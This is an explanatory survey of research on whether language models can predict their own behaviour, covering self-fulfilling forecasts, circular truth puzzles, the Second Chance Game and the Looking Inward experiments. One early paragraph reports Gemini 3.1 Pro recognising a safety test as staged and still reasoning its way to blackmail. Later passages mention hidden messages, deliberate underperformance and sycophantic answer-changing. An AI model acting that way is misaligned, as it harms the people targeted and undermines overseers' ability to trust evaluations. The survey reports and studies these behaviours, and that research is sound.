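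People often say what they are going to do, such as "I'm going for a walk", without inferring it from their past behaviour. The philosopher J. David Velleman built a theory of intention on such cases. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) he argued that a person deciding what to do may be entitled to believe any of several incompatible things about their next act, even if the evidence available beforehand doesn't settle the matter, because whichever they believe will come true. On his account, an intention is a self-fulfilling belief that the person holds because they want to make it true. Without that desire, a self-fulfilling belief isn't a decision. An insomniac who expects to lie awake may do so because the expectation worries them, but they haven't chosen to.

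*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It treats a model as a predictor whose outputs have effects, and defines the model's actions as beliefs that are more likely to come true when the predictor holds them. For a person, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads to the grabbing, while "The sun will rise" isn't, because the sun rises whatever anyone believes. "I will be hydrated" is harder to classify because it also tends to fulfil itself, but only by leading the person to drink. The essay therefore counts as actions only a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that captures everything the predictor has learned about how its beliefs produce behaviour.

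The essay's main evidence is the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in staged safety tests. The model sometimes recognised a test as artificial and behaved badly anyway. In one case it reasoned that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". According to the essay, the model works out which story it is in and continues that story, without a stable preference about the result. The transcript fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the model treated the test as a game in which nobody could get hurt. The theory still lacks a full mathematical model, as the essay acknowledges.

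The distinction matters in a test even if the theory is wrong, because a researcher can measure how much a stated prediction affects the behaviour. The researcher can write the model's earlier statement for it, as Armstrong did with yes/no answers. If the model picks 3 after a planted "I will pick 3" and 7 after a planted "I will pick 7", the statement determines the choice, as a decision would. If it picks 7 in both cases, the statement has little influence, and an unaided prediction of 7 would have correctly described a tendency the model already had.

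When forecasts are probabilities, the same experiment gives a slope, which measures how much the forecast changes the model's behavior. Suppose the model performs an act in 30% of runs after a planted forecast of 0 and in 80% after a planted forecast of 1. If the response is linear between those points, the probability of the act after a forecast of p is 0.3 + 0.5p, as in the worked example. A slope of 0 would mean that the forecast only predicted the act and had no effect on it. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, any forecast would be accurate because it changed the behavior to match. That accuracy would show that the model's behavior follows its forecasts, which is useful to know but isn't self-knowledge.

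## Circular statements with exactly one solution

A question that refers to its own answer can have exactly one right answer, as with the earlier question about whether the answer has three, four or five letters. A model can still get such a question wrong by mistaking its circularity for a contradiction. Puzzles about truth make this mistake easy to study, because their solutions don't depend on how the model behaves.

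### Solving a circle by listing the cases

Suppose three people each make one statement:

- Ann: "Ben's statement is true or Cara's statement is true."
- Ben: "Ann's statement is true."
- Cara: "Ann's statement is not true."

Following the references from one person to the next never settles which statements are true, because Ann's statement depends on Ben's and Cara's, and both of theirs depend on Ann's. But there are only eight ways to assign true (T) and false (F) to three statements, so a reader can assume each combination in turn and work out what follows.

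| Assumed for Ann, Ben, Cara | What follows | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | T, T, F | no |
| T, T, F | T, T, F | **yes** |
| T, F, T | T, T, F | no |
| T, F, F | F, T, F | no |
| F, T, T | T, F, T | no |
| F, T, F | T, F, T | no |
| F, F, T | T, F, T | no |
| F, F, F | F, F, T | no |

Ann and Ben are right and Cara is wrong. The table maps each combination to a combination, and the solution is its only fixed point.

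The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), which uses numbered sentences instead of speakers. Here a reader could also start with any guess, replace it with what follows from it, and reach the solution within three steps. But this method can fail on a pair of sentences from Löwe's *Revision Forever!*, which amount to "At least one of these two sentences is false" and "Both of these sentences are false". The only solution, which a reader can find by checking all four cases, is that the first is true and the second false. Someone who starts by assuming that both are true will conclude that both are false, then that both are true, and so on forever.

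Löwe calls it an urban legend that self-reference alone causes the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). The same pair can be extended to a list of n sentences in which sentence number k is "At least k of these n sentences are false". If f of them are false, then the first f sentences are true and the other n − f are false, so f must equal n − f. The list therefore has exactly one solution when n is even, with the first half true and the second half false, and no solution when n is odd, even though the wording follows the same pattern in both cases. With n = 1, the list is just the liar sentence.

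Contradiction doesn't require a circle either. Löwe describes the philosopher Yablo's example of an endless list in which each sentence is "All later sentences are false". If any sentence were true, all later ones would be false. But the next sentence would then also be true, because every sentence after it is false. So no sentence can be true, but then the first one is true, because all later ones are false.

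### Phantom paradoxes

*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested whether four language models confuse circularity with contradiction. The models were Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (11 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (8 billion). Each question was about one item in a set of linked statements. The model could explain its reasoning briefly and then had to answer "true", "false", "underdetermined" or "inconsistent". The prompt defined "inconsistent" to mean that no assignment of values satisfies all the conditions.

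The prompt also ruled out any third truth value. Philosophers often allow one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most theories that do would leave all three statements in the example neither true nor false. Without the rule, answering that Ann's statement has no truth value would be defensible, but answering "inconsistent" still would not be, because a consistent assignment exists.

The main comparison used 56 circular systems, each written in two wordings. Every system had exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always the wrong answer. Bae calls the error of judging a solvable problem inconsistent a "phantom paradox".

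Knights-and-knaves puzzles are an older test of the same kind. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes a version with two islanders, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. Each makes one statement about who is which, and exactly one solution fits. Bae points out that every such puzzle is circular, so a low score can't show whether the circularity or the general difficulty of the logic caused the errors. The study therefore used three kinds of control.

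The first was a twin without a cycle, in which Bae replaced the references that closed the circle with their values in the solution. In the example, Ann's references to Ben and Cara would become "true" and "false". Her statement is then true whatever the others' values are, and Ben's and Cara's values follow from hers. The twin has the same answer and almost the same wording, so neither the answer nor the wording can explain a difference in the models' replies. However, the twin is also easier, because it no longer requires a search through the cases.

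The second control required the same search but did not mention truth. The example would become a problem about three variables in which a equals "b or c", b equals a, and c is the opposite of a. Checking the same eight cases gives the same solution, so if models call only the original inconsistent, logical difficulty can't be the reason.

The third dealt with unfamiliar wording. Statements about one another's truth are rare in ordinary text, and models often do worse on improbable text. Bae measured perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. Before the model answered anything, Bae matched circular problems with non-circular ones that had about the same perplexity for that model.

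On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on circular problems than on the twins without a cycle. The gap was 36.4 points when compared with the twins that don't mention truth, and 37.1 when compared with the controls matched on perplexity. The percentages below, calculated from Bae's counts, show how much the models differed on the first two controls.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": no cycle | "Inconsistent": no talk of truth | Correct: circular | Correct: no cycle | Correct: no talk of truth |
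|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

Gemma and the larger Llama show the effect most clearly. The smaller Llama often answered "inconsistent" even when a problem had no cycle, so its errors partly reflect a general tendency to give that answer. Qwen made the mistake least often, and its 7-point gap between circular problems and problems that don't mention truth could be due to chance. The perplexity control is also weak for Qwen, because Bae found suitable matches for only 26 of 144 circular problems, versus at least 131 for each other model.

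The last column shows that removing the talk of truth made the models less accurate, even though it nearly eliminated the phantom paradoxes. Of 224 answers to these twins, 40 were correct, 20 were "inconsistent" and 23 were unreadable. The other 141 must have been "underdetermined" or the wrong truth value. So the logic was hard for these models in either form, and the circular talk of truth changed which mistake they made. A researcher who recorded only the share of correct answers would have missed this effect, or even concluded that talk of truth helps.

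Individual answers were unstable even at temperature zero. Rerunning 256 prompts one at a time reproduced only 175 of the original labels. The gap between circular problems and their twins without a cycle did not shrink in the reruns, so the instability matters more for claims about single answers than for the averages. Bae noticed the effect in a small pilot, then settled on the behavioural tests before collecting the main responses, which makes it less likely that the result came from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

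### Self-reference that settles

None of the circular problems in the main test could be settled by following references step by step. The results therefore don't show whether self-reference in general misled the models or only the kind that can't be settled this way. Bae used a smaller set of problems in ordinary English to distinguish these possibilities.

Compare two sentences of this general kind:

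- "At least one of these is the case: seven is odd, or this sentence is true."
- "At least one of these is the case: this sentence is true, or this sentence is false."

Both sentences refer to themselves, and both are true if "true" and "false" are the only options. A reader can tell immediately that the first is true because seven is odd. The second can't be worked out step by step, because each part depends on the value of the whole sentence. A reader has to try both values and notice that if the sentence were false, it would be true. Philosophers call sentences like the first "grounded", a term from Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth.

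The models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points less often for self-referential statements that settle in finitely many steps than for ones that have the same solution but don't settle that way. This suggests that self-reference itself isn't the main problem. The evidence is more limited than in the main test because it comes from only 16 pairs of wordings, which aren't independent logical structures. Some of the unsettled statements also have contradictory content. For example, "Both are the case: this sentence is true, and this sentence is false" is false, but a model might call it inconsistent because its two parts conflict.

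### Looking for the answer inside the network

Bae also looked for the correct truth value inside the models before they began to write. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. In many models, the lists for true and false statements tend to differ along a particular direction, so researchers can use that direction to roughly gauge whether the model represents something as true.

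Bae built such a gauge for each layer from 128 arithmetic statements. A gauge counted only if it gave a true statement a higher reading than a false one at least 90% of the time on arithmetic statements left out of the fitting. Bae took a reading at the last token of each question. The reading leaned towards the correct value of the item in question for the twins without a cycle, but not for the circular problems. The average difference was 0.31 standard deviations, in the same direction in all four models.

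The missing value shouldn't be surprising, because a person who has just read the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Cara doesn't yet know who is right either. Bae took the reading before Qwen wrote any reasoning, and Qwen went on to solve 64% of the circular problems without a readable value at that point. It may have worked out the answer while writing. The value could also be present in a form that a gauge built from arithmetic can't detect. Bae didn't alter the network's internal states to see whether the answers would change.

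The missing value cannot explain the phantom paradoxes by itself either. The gauge also failed to find the value in the twins that do not mention truth, and the models rarely called those twins inconsistent.

Two other predictions about the networks failed. Bae expected circular problems to cause more revision in the late layers and to make the model spread its attention more widely over earlier tokens. On average, late revision hardly differed between the circular problems and their twins without a cycle, and attention was slightly less spread out on the circular ones. In an April 2026 version of the study, Bae had reported that attention was much more spread out on paradoxes than on ordinary prompts. That version used different prompts and a somewhat different measure, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the comparison with twins is a better test of the effect of circularity.

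### Earlier tests with statements about wording

In 2024, Thrush and colleagues collected a different kind of self-referential sentence. The truth of these sentences usually depends on features such as word counts and spelling, which a reader can check without first knowing whether the sentence is true.

The evaluation set contains 200 pairs of statements. The two statements in a pair start the same way, but one ending makes the statement true and the other makes it false. The false ending would be correct if the statement described only its opening words, as with "The penultimate word in this sentence is".

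Thrush and colleagues scored the models on two tests. In the generation test, a model passed if it gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. In the other test, the model judged completed statements as true or false and earned half a point for each correct judgement in a pair, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. In a variant of this second test, the model only had to lean more towards "true" for the true statement than for the false one.

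Most models scored close to 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only one to beat chance on every measure Thrush and colleagues could apply to it, with scores from 59% to 66%. Paid online workers scored 89% and 93% on two comparable measures. The model scores date from January 2024, so they don't show what current models can do.

A control showed that self-reference wasn't the main difficulty here either. Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 pairs so that each statement described the sentence after it instead of itself. Most models still scored near chance. GPT-4 did somewhat better on every measure, by 1 to 12 points, but only one of those gains was clearly larger than the margin of error. One original sentence claims that all of its words are repeated, which is false because the last two, "are repeated", appear only once. GPT-4 judged it true, and made the same mistake when a separate sentence made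 the claim about the original.

Correct answers could also come from wrong counts. The statement 'The numerical digit symbol "1" appears in this sentence exactly 1 plus one times' is true because the digit appears twice. GPT-4 answered "true", but it counted one digit and one occurrence of the word "one".

### When a wrong answer is a mistake in logic

If a model called the question about three, four or five letters a paradox, a self-prediction test would record a failure. But the model could have found the answer, "four", just by trying the three options and counting letters, without knowing anything about its own tendencies. The failure is the same kind of mistake as a phantom paradox.

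When an item combines circular logic with a real question about the model's behaviour, a wrong answer could come from poor self-knowledge, poor logic or both. A matched item that keeps the logic but replaces the behaviour with an outside fact can help separate these causes. Recording which wrong answer the model gave also helps, because answering "inconsistent" points to a different problem than making a confident but false prediction.

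The difficulty may be smaller for stronger models. Of the four models Bae tested, the most accurate had one of the two smallest gaps between circular problems and their non-circular twins, but none of the four was closed or specialised in reasoning. A researcher still can't assume that a model's logic is good enough without measuring it separately.

Asking a model to weed out paradoxical test questions is also risky. The four models in Bae's study called solvable circular problems inconsistent 45% of the time. On a small set of ordinary constraint problems that had no solution, they answered "inconsistent" in only 3 of 32 cases. A model could therefore discard sound questions and keep ones that have no correct answer, such as "Will you answer no to this question?" A short program that tries every possible answer is more reliable. It needs n checks for a question with n options, or 2^k for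 k linked statements that can each be true or false.

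## The Second Chance Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests self-prediction with the Second Chance Game, which asks a model to give a different answer from the one it gave in an earlier run. A model can follow this instruction, but nobody can follow "Give a different answer from the one you are giving now", which is self-defeating in the same way as "Will you answer no to this question?"

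A model first answers a question in an ordinary run. Ackerman then shows it the same question in a fresh run, without its earlier answer, and tells it, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The model succeeds if its new answer differs from the old one, so it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compares this to retaking a test after forgetting your answers, with a sheet that shows only which ones were wrong. A sensible test-taker would notice which answer comes to mind and pick another.

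Suppose the model originally chose B from four options. In the game, B is then wrong and A, C and D are correct, whatever the model does in the second run. The first run is already over, so the model can't change its first answer by predicting it. The model goes against its prediction only in the second run, and it never has to predict its second answer.

The game scores a choice that depends on the model's prediction, so the model doesn't have to state it. Ackerman wanted to avoid relying on self-descriptions, because models have trained on a great deal of introspective writing and can imitate it. But to succeed, a model must both anticipate its answer and avoid it, so a model that could only anticipate it would look as if it couldn't predict itself.

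xAI's Grok 3 may be such a model. In another of Ackerman's experiments, it sometimes volunteered what it would have answered to a factual question, and these answers often matched the ones it had given earlier. Yet on the same set of questions, the Second Chance Game did not make it change its answers any more often.

### Measuring a change of answer

Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. Ackerman also converted each set to the other format, and called the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA "SimpleMC". The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released them between February 2024 and August 2025. None had special training for the game. In the multiple-choice format, their average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75%, so the message that an answer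 was incorrect was often false.

A change of prompt can also alter a model's answers by itself. To measure this, Ackerman ran a version with neutral wording: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." It also left out a line in the standing instructions about the previous and new answers. The main score compares the share of answers that change in the game, c, with the share that change under the neutral wording, n:

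normalised lift = (c − n) / (1 − n)

For example, if a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% under the neutral wording, its normalised lift is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. A model that changed every answer in the game would score 1, and one that changed the same share in both would score 0.

A high lift alone doesn't show self-knowledge. Three of the four options count as a change, so a model that chose at random would change 75% of its answers. With the same neutral rate of 20%, its lift would be about 0.69, far above the 0.375 in the example. Researchers therefore need to look at which answers a model changes to.

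### Which models succeeded

Many models changed their answers more often in the game than under the neutral wording, and newer and larger models tended to do so more. But even the best model changed its answers only about half as much as it should have. Lift did not differ significantly between factual and scientific questions, or between multiple-choice and short answers.

Ackerman then tested three strategies that could raise the change rate without self-prediction. This analysis used the multiple-choice sets and twelve models, counting versions with and without written reasoning as separate models.

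Every model with a significant lift beat chance on the questions it first got wrong, which rules out pure guessing.

A model that deliberately picked implausible options would not favour the option that had ranked second in its first run. Three options remain after a model rejects its first answer, so it would pick its former second choice a third of the time by chance.

A model that added noise to its choice would spread its probability more evenly over the options. Entropy measures this spread. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely.

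| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | passed every check | passed every check |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no reasoning | passed every check | no significant lift |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | lift, but higher entropy | lift, but higher entropy |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no significant lift | lift, but higher entropy |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, with reasoning | lift, but second choice not favoured | lift, but second choice not favoured |
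| DeepSeek Chat | no significant lift | lift, but second choice not favoured |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no significant lift | no significant lift |

Only the three GPT models passed every check on both sets. Ackerman suggests that something in the later stages of OpenAI's training may be responsible, but the experiment didn't test this.

Failing a check doesn't prove that a model can't predict itself. A model could anticipate its earlier answer and also become less sure which alternative to choose, which would raise its entropy. The second-choice check is hard to interpret for models that reason in writing. By the time they answer, they usually put nearly all the probability on one option, so the ranking of the others may mean little.

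An interim report on the experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, covers fewer models but gives exact figures for four of them. The first two columns of numbers show how often a model that changed its answer switched to its original second choice.

| Model | Second choice, GPQA | Second choice, SimpleMC | Entropy change, GPQA | Entropy change, SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
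| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

The GPT models tended to move to the option they had originally ranked second rather than scatter their answers, and they were more certain of the new answer than of the old one. GPT-4o's result on GPQA is the weakest, since the margin of error for its 43.5% extends down to 35.2%, barely above one in three. The interim report treats GPT-4.1 as the strongest case and suggests that the other models may have been making up for an inability to predict themselves. The later paper accepts the results for all three GPT models.

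### Two related games

Ackerman's companion test, the Delegate Game, measures whether a model can predict that its answer will be right, rather than which answer it will give. For each question, the model can answer or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The highest partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly earlier was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, after controlling for surface signs of difficulty such as the question's length and topic.

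*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used another game to test whether models notice gaps in their own knowledge. The model plays a character in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. Suppose the character leaves the room after seeing someone put a ball in a bag, while others stay behind. If the model will have to name what is in the bag, it should give up half a point to ask its teammate, because somebody may have swapped the object. If the character never left the room, the model should answer without asking.

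A model that always asked or never asked would be right half the time, and no model that answered without written reasoning did notably better. Yet recent models matched human players at spotting when a teammate's information was out of date. In a follow-up, some of these models averaged 53% on their own knowledge and 89% on the teammate's. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew what, their score on their own knowledge rose to 92%, so they understood the rules but had trouble working out what their own character had missed. Some models reached human level with written reasoning.

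This weakness concerns what a character called "you" could have seen, which is different from predicting what a model will output, so it doesn't contradict the GPT results in the Second Chance Game. But it makes it risky to treat success in that game as a sign of general self-knowledge.

### Whether the message changes the model's mind

The GPT results have another possible explanation. The word "incorrect" could give a model information about the question, for instance that the obvious answer is a trap. The model could then avoid the most plausible option without considering its own answer.

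Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.5, C 0.3, and A and D 0.1 each. If it rules out B and rescales the rest, C rises to 0.6 and A and D to 0.2 each. The model now picks C, its former second choice, and its entropy falls by about a fifth. If B really was wrong, the model has a good chance of being right. The GPT models showed this pattern. The arithmetic is the same whether the model ruled out B because it predicted its own answer or because B looked like the trap.

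Other experiments show that criticism without reasons can change models' answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models this way, and they abandoned some correct answers and corrected some wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, one of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and two other models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them. However, Lee's models had their earlier answers in the conversation, so the criticism referred to a particular option. In the Second Chance Game, the model has to work out which option the criticism applies to.

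The neutral wording only partly addresses this objection. It controls for the repeated question and the hidden answer, but it removes both the claim of error and the instruction to choose differently, so it can't separate their effects.

Ackerman also tried a milder prompt that kept the claim of error but said only "Choose again". According to the interim report, the change rate was just 3.0 percentage points higher with the full prompt than with the milder one on GPQA, and 4.4 points higher on SimpleMC. The claim of error therefore probably produced most of the lift in models where the lift was large. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model can infer from the claim of error that it should pick something else.

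The entropy of Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose with the claim of error but not with the neutral wording, which also suggests that the claim affects how a model assesses the options. Ackerman raises the possibility that such models add variability strategically because they can't predict themselves well. A loss of confidence would also explain the increase.

A further result fits self-prediction poorly. If a model is sure what it would have answered, it should be able to avoid that answer every time. If it is torn evenly between four options, it will repeat its earlier choice a quarter of the time by chance. Self-prediction should therefore produce more changes when the model was more certain in the first run, but Ackerman found that models changed more when they had been less certain. (The interim report gives the opposite sign but draws the same conclusion from it, so it probably contains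 a slip.)

A change of mind would explain this, because weakly held answers are easier to overturn. Ordinary instability would too, because such answers can also change under a neutral prompt. A third possibility is that a model can identify its earlier answer but repeats it because it is confident that the answer is true and the message false. In that case, the game would underestimate the model's self-knowledge.

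Two other prompts could help separate these explanations, but Ackerman ran neither. One would tell the model that its earlier answer was lost and ask for a different one. The model would still have to predict its own answer, but it would have no reason to doubt the obvious answer. The other would tell the model that someone else's answer was wrong. If the model moved to its second choice just as often, the lift wouldn't depend on predicting its own answer.

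Even a model that predicts its earlier answer could do so by solving the question again, then choosing a different answer. The Second Chance Game therefore doesn't test for introspection by the stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which requires a second-order computation, one that concerns the model's own states and not just the question. In a conference poster on the study, Ackerman (2026) acknowledges that later training may have taught the models facts about their own knowledge. The game also doesn't test whether another model could predict the same answers equally well.

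## Looking Inward: self-prediction against prediction by another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The researchers trained both models on the same kind of records of how the first one behaves, then asked both to predict what it would do on new prompts. The second model's task is called cross-prediction. If the first model predicts itself better, the records alone can't explain its success. Binder and colleagues treat such an advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

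"Looking Inward" says that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't qualify, because a model can learn its name from training data. The definition rules out some sources of self-knowledge but doesn't specify how the model accesses the fact.

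### Asking for the second character

Suppose a model receives the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and answers "Togo". In a separate context, it reads "Suppose you were asked the following", then the same prompt, then a question about its answer, such as what the second character would be. The correct prediction is "o". Binder and colleagues call the second prompt a hypothetical question, and they take the correct answer from the model's behaviour at temperature 0.

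"Looking Inward" asks models for a property of their output because a model could reproduce the whole output without predicting anything. If the question were "What would your output be?", the model could ignore the words around the prompt and answer the prompt, giving the same answer it would give to the prompt alone.

The models also had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so they had to choose a country and extract its second letter in a single pass through their layers. With written reasoning, a model could first write "Togo" and then read off the second letter.

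The prompts came from twelve datasets. The models trained on six and met the other six only in the test.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Test only |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | Wikipedia | stories |
| Continue a list | countries, colours | animals, English words |
| Choose between two actions | gaining wealth, gaining power | short-term gain, self-preservation |
| Answer an exam question | ARC (school science) | MMLU (many subjects) |

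Training and testing used the same kinds of questions about a model's answers. Some asked for the answer's first, second or third character or word. Others asked whether the answer would start with a vowel, be an even number, fit a description such as "wealth-seeking", or be among certain listed options. The test therefore measures whether self-prediction carries over to new prompts, but provides little evidence about new kinds of question.

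### What training achieved

Each model trained on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with their correct answers. On the six new datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Models without this training also do poorly on *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), another set of self-prediction tasks.

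Some of the gain probably came from models answering more often. Untrained models refused or didn't properly answer about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. Trained models nearly always gave a usable answer, so refusals have little effect on comparisons between them.

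Accuracy also varied widely with the question. After training, GPT-4o was right 92.3% of the time about whether its choice would be among the listed options, 63.2% about its first word, and 8.8% about its third word. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing works much better on a yes/no question than on a question about a word. On the third word, the trained model didn't beat the baseline.

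### The comparison with an outsider

A model might improve at predicting itself just by learning patterns that any model could find in 30,000 examples. Cross-prediction tests this by training a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number and mix of examples, reached only 31.8%, even though it was the more capable model overall. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results.

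GPT-4 also predicted its own behavior better than another model did. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points on the new datasets, and it had no advantage on the datasets used in training.

The comparison is fair only if the other model had a real chance to learn the first model's behaviour. Training the first model to predict itself slightly changes its behaviour, so Binder and colleagues trained the other model on the first model's behaviour after that change. This gave the other model a small advantage, because the first model had learned to predict itself from its behaviour before the change.

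More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The wording of the questions didn't explain the gap either. The questions put to the outside model said "you" even though they were about a different model, which might have confused it. But replacing "you" with "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

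The 17-point gap for Llama may be slightly too large, though. GPT-4o reached 35.1% with 30,000 examples in the analysis that varied the amount of data, compared with 31.8% in the main experiment. The higher figure would reduce the gap to about 13 points, which is still substantial.

### Predicting how often an answer occurs

Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. "Cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second character, so a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" in 70% of runs. Binder and colleagues tested calibration with 1,000 prompts, sampling each 20 times at temperature 1. They measured the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the model's answers had a property and how often the predictor predicted that property, so a smaller gap means better calibration.

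| Model predicted | Property | Trained to predict itself | Trained outsider | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | Fits a description | 6.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | Among listed options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 70B | First word | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 70B | Second character | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
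| Llama 70B | Fits a description | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama 70B | Among listed options | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

The self-trained model had the smallest gap in seven of the eight rows. This is surprising because the training examples contained only answers at temperature 0, so they didn't show how often a model would give a different answer to the same prompt. The exception is Llama's predictions about whether its choices would fit a description, where the outsider did better and training didn't help.

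### Changing the behaviour

A model could also do well by memorising a description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its predictions changed too. They took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions.

"Looking Inward" then tested GPT-4o on other prompts where its answers had changed. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continued it with "China", predicting "h" as the second character of its answer would match the new behaviour, and predicting "o" would match the old. On average, 35.4% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 21.7% matched the old.

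When the correct answer to a yes/no question has changed, any prediction must match either the old behaviour or the new one, so guessing would match the new one half the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 76.0% of the time when it was asked whether its choice would fit a description, and 66.4% when asked whether its choice would be among the listed options.

GPT-4 gave similar results, but the effect was weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B. When Llama predicted whether its choice would be among the listed options, 69.6% of its predictions matched its old behaviour. Larger amounts of this fine-tuning also made models lose the ability to predict themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that GPT-4o and GPT-4 rely on a memorised self-description. The evidence is much less clear for Llama, which had the largest advantage over another model in predicting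 its own behaviour.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating its answer internally. Suppose the hypothetical question asks for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Some layers of the network would first compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers would pick out the "u". Because the model would be using the same computation that produces its habits, it wouldn't need a description of them.

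Self-simulation would explain why the model's predictions followed its changed behaviour, since fine-tuning changes how the model simulates itself. It would also explain the good calibration, if the model simulates several likely answers instead of one.

The pattern of errors also fits the explanation that a model predicts its answers by simulating them. Trained GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answer with 61.6% accuracy, the second with 15.1% and the third with 8.6%. To predict the second word, a model would have to simulate several steps of generation at once. Accuracy fell less for characters, from 58.4% for the first to 38.7% for the third, perhaps because the first three characters often belong to a single token.

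These results support the hypothesis only indirectly, because Binder and colleagues tested behaviour and left the search for such a process inside the network to later work.

### Where the advantage disappears

If models predict themselves by simulation, they should fail to predict long outputs, because a single pass can't simulate hundreds of tokens. As expected, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of an answer, or whether their review of a film would be positive.

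Self-prediction training on short answers didn't improve self-knowledge in general. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it, while a control version trained on similar tasks that didn't require self-knowledge scored 0.49. The only clear gain was on a token-prediction task that closely resembles the training, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. The training also didn't clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, hide messages in text, or underperform on purpose.

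In the preprint of *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?". Giving way like this is a form of sycophancy. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama slightly better, at 76.5%. The conference version leaves out this comparison.

Llama's 74.5% is much higher than its 48.5% average in the main experiment, but only in the main experiment did it predict itself better than another model could. Whether a model gives in may depend on visible features of the question, such as its difficulty. If so, another model could learn the pattern from examples, and Llama may have learned it the same way.

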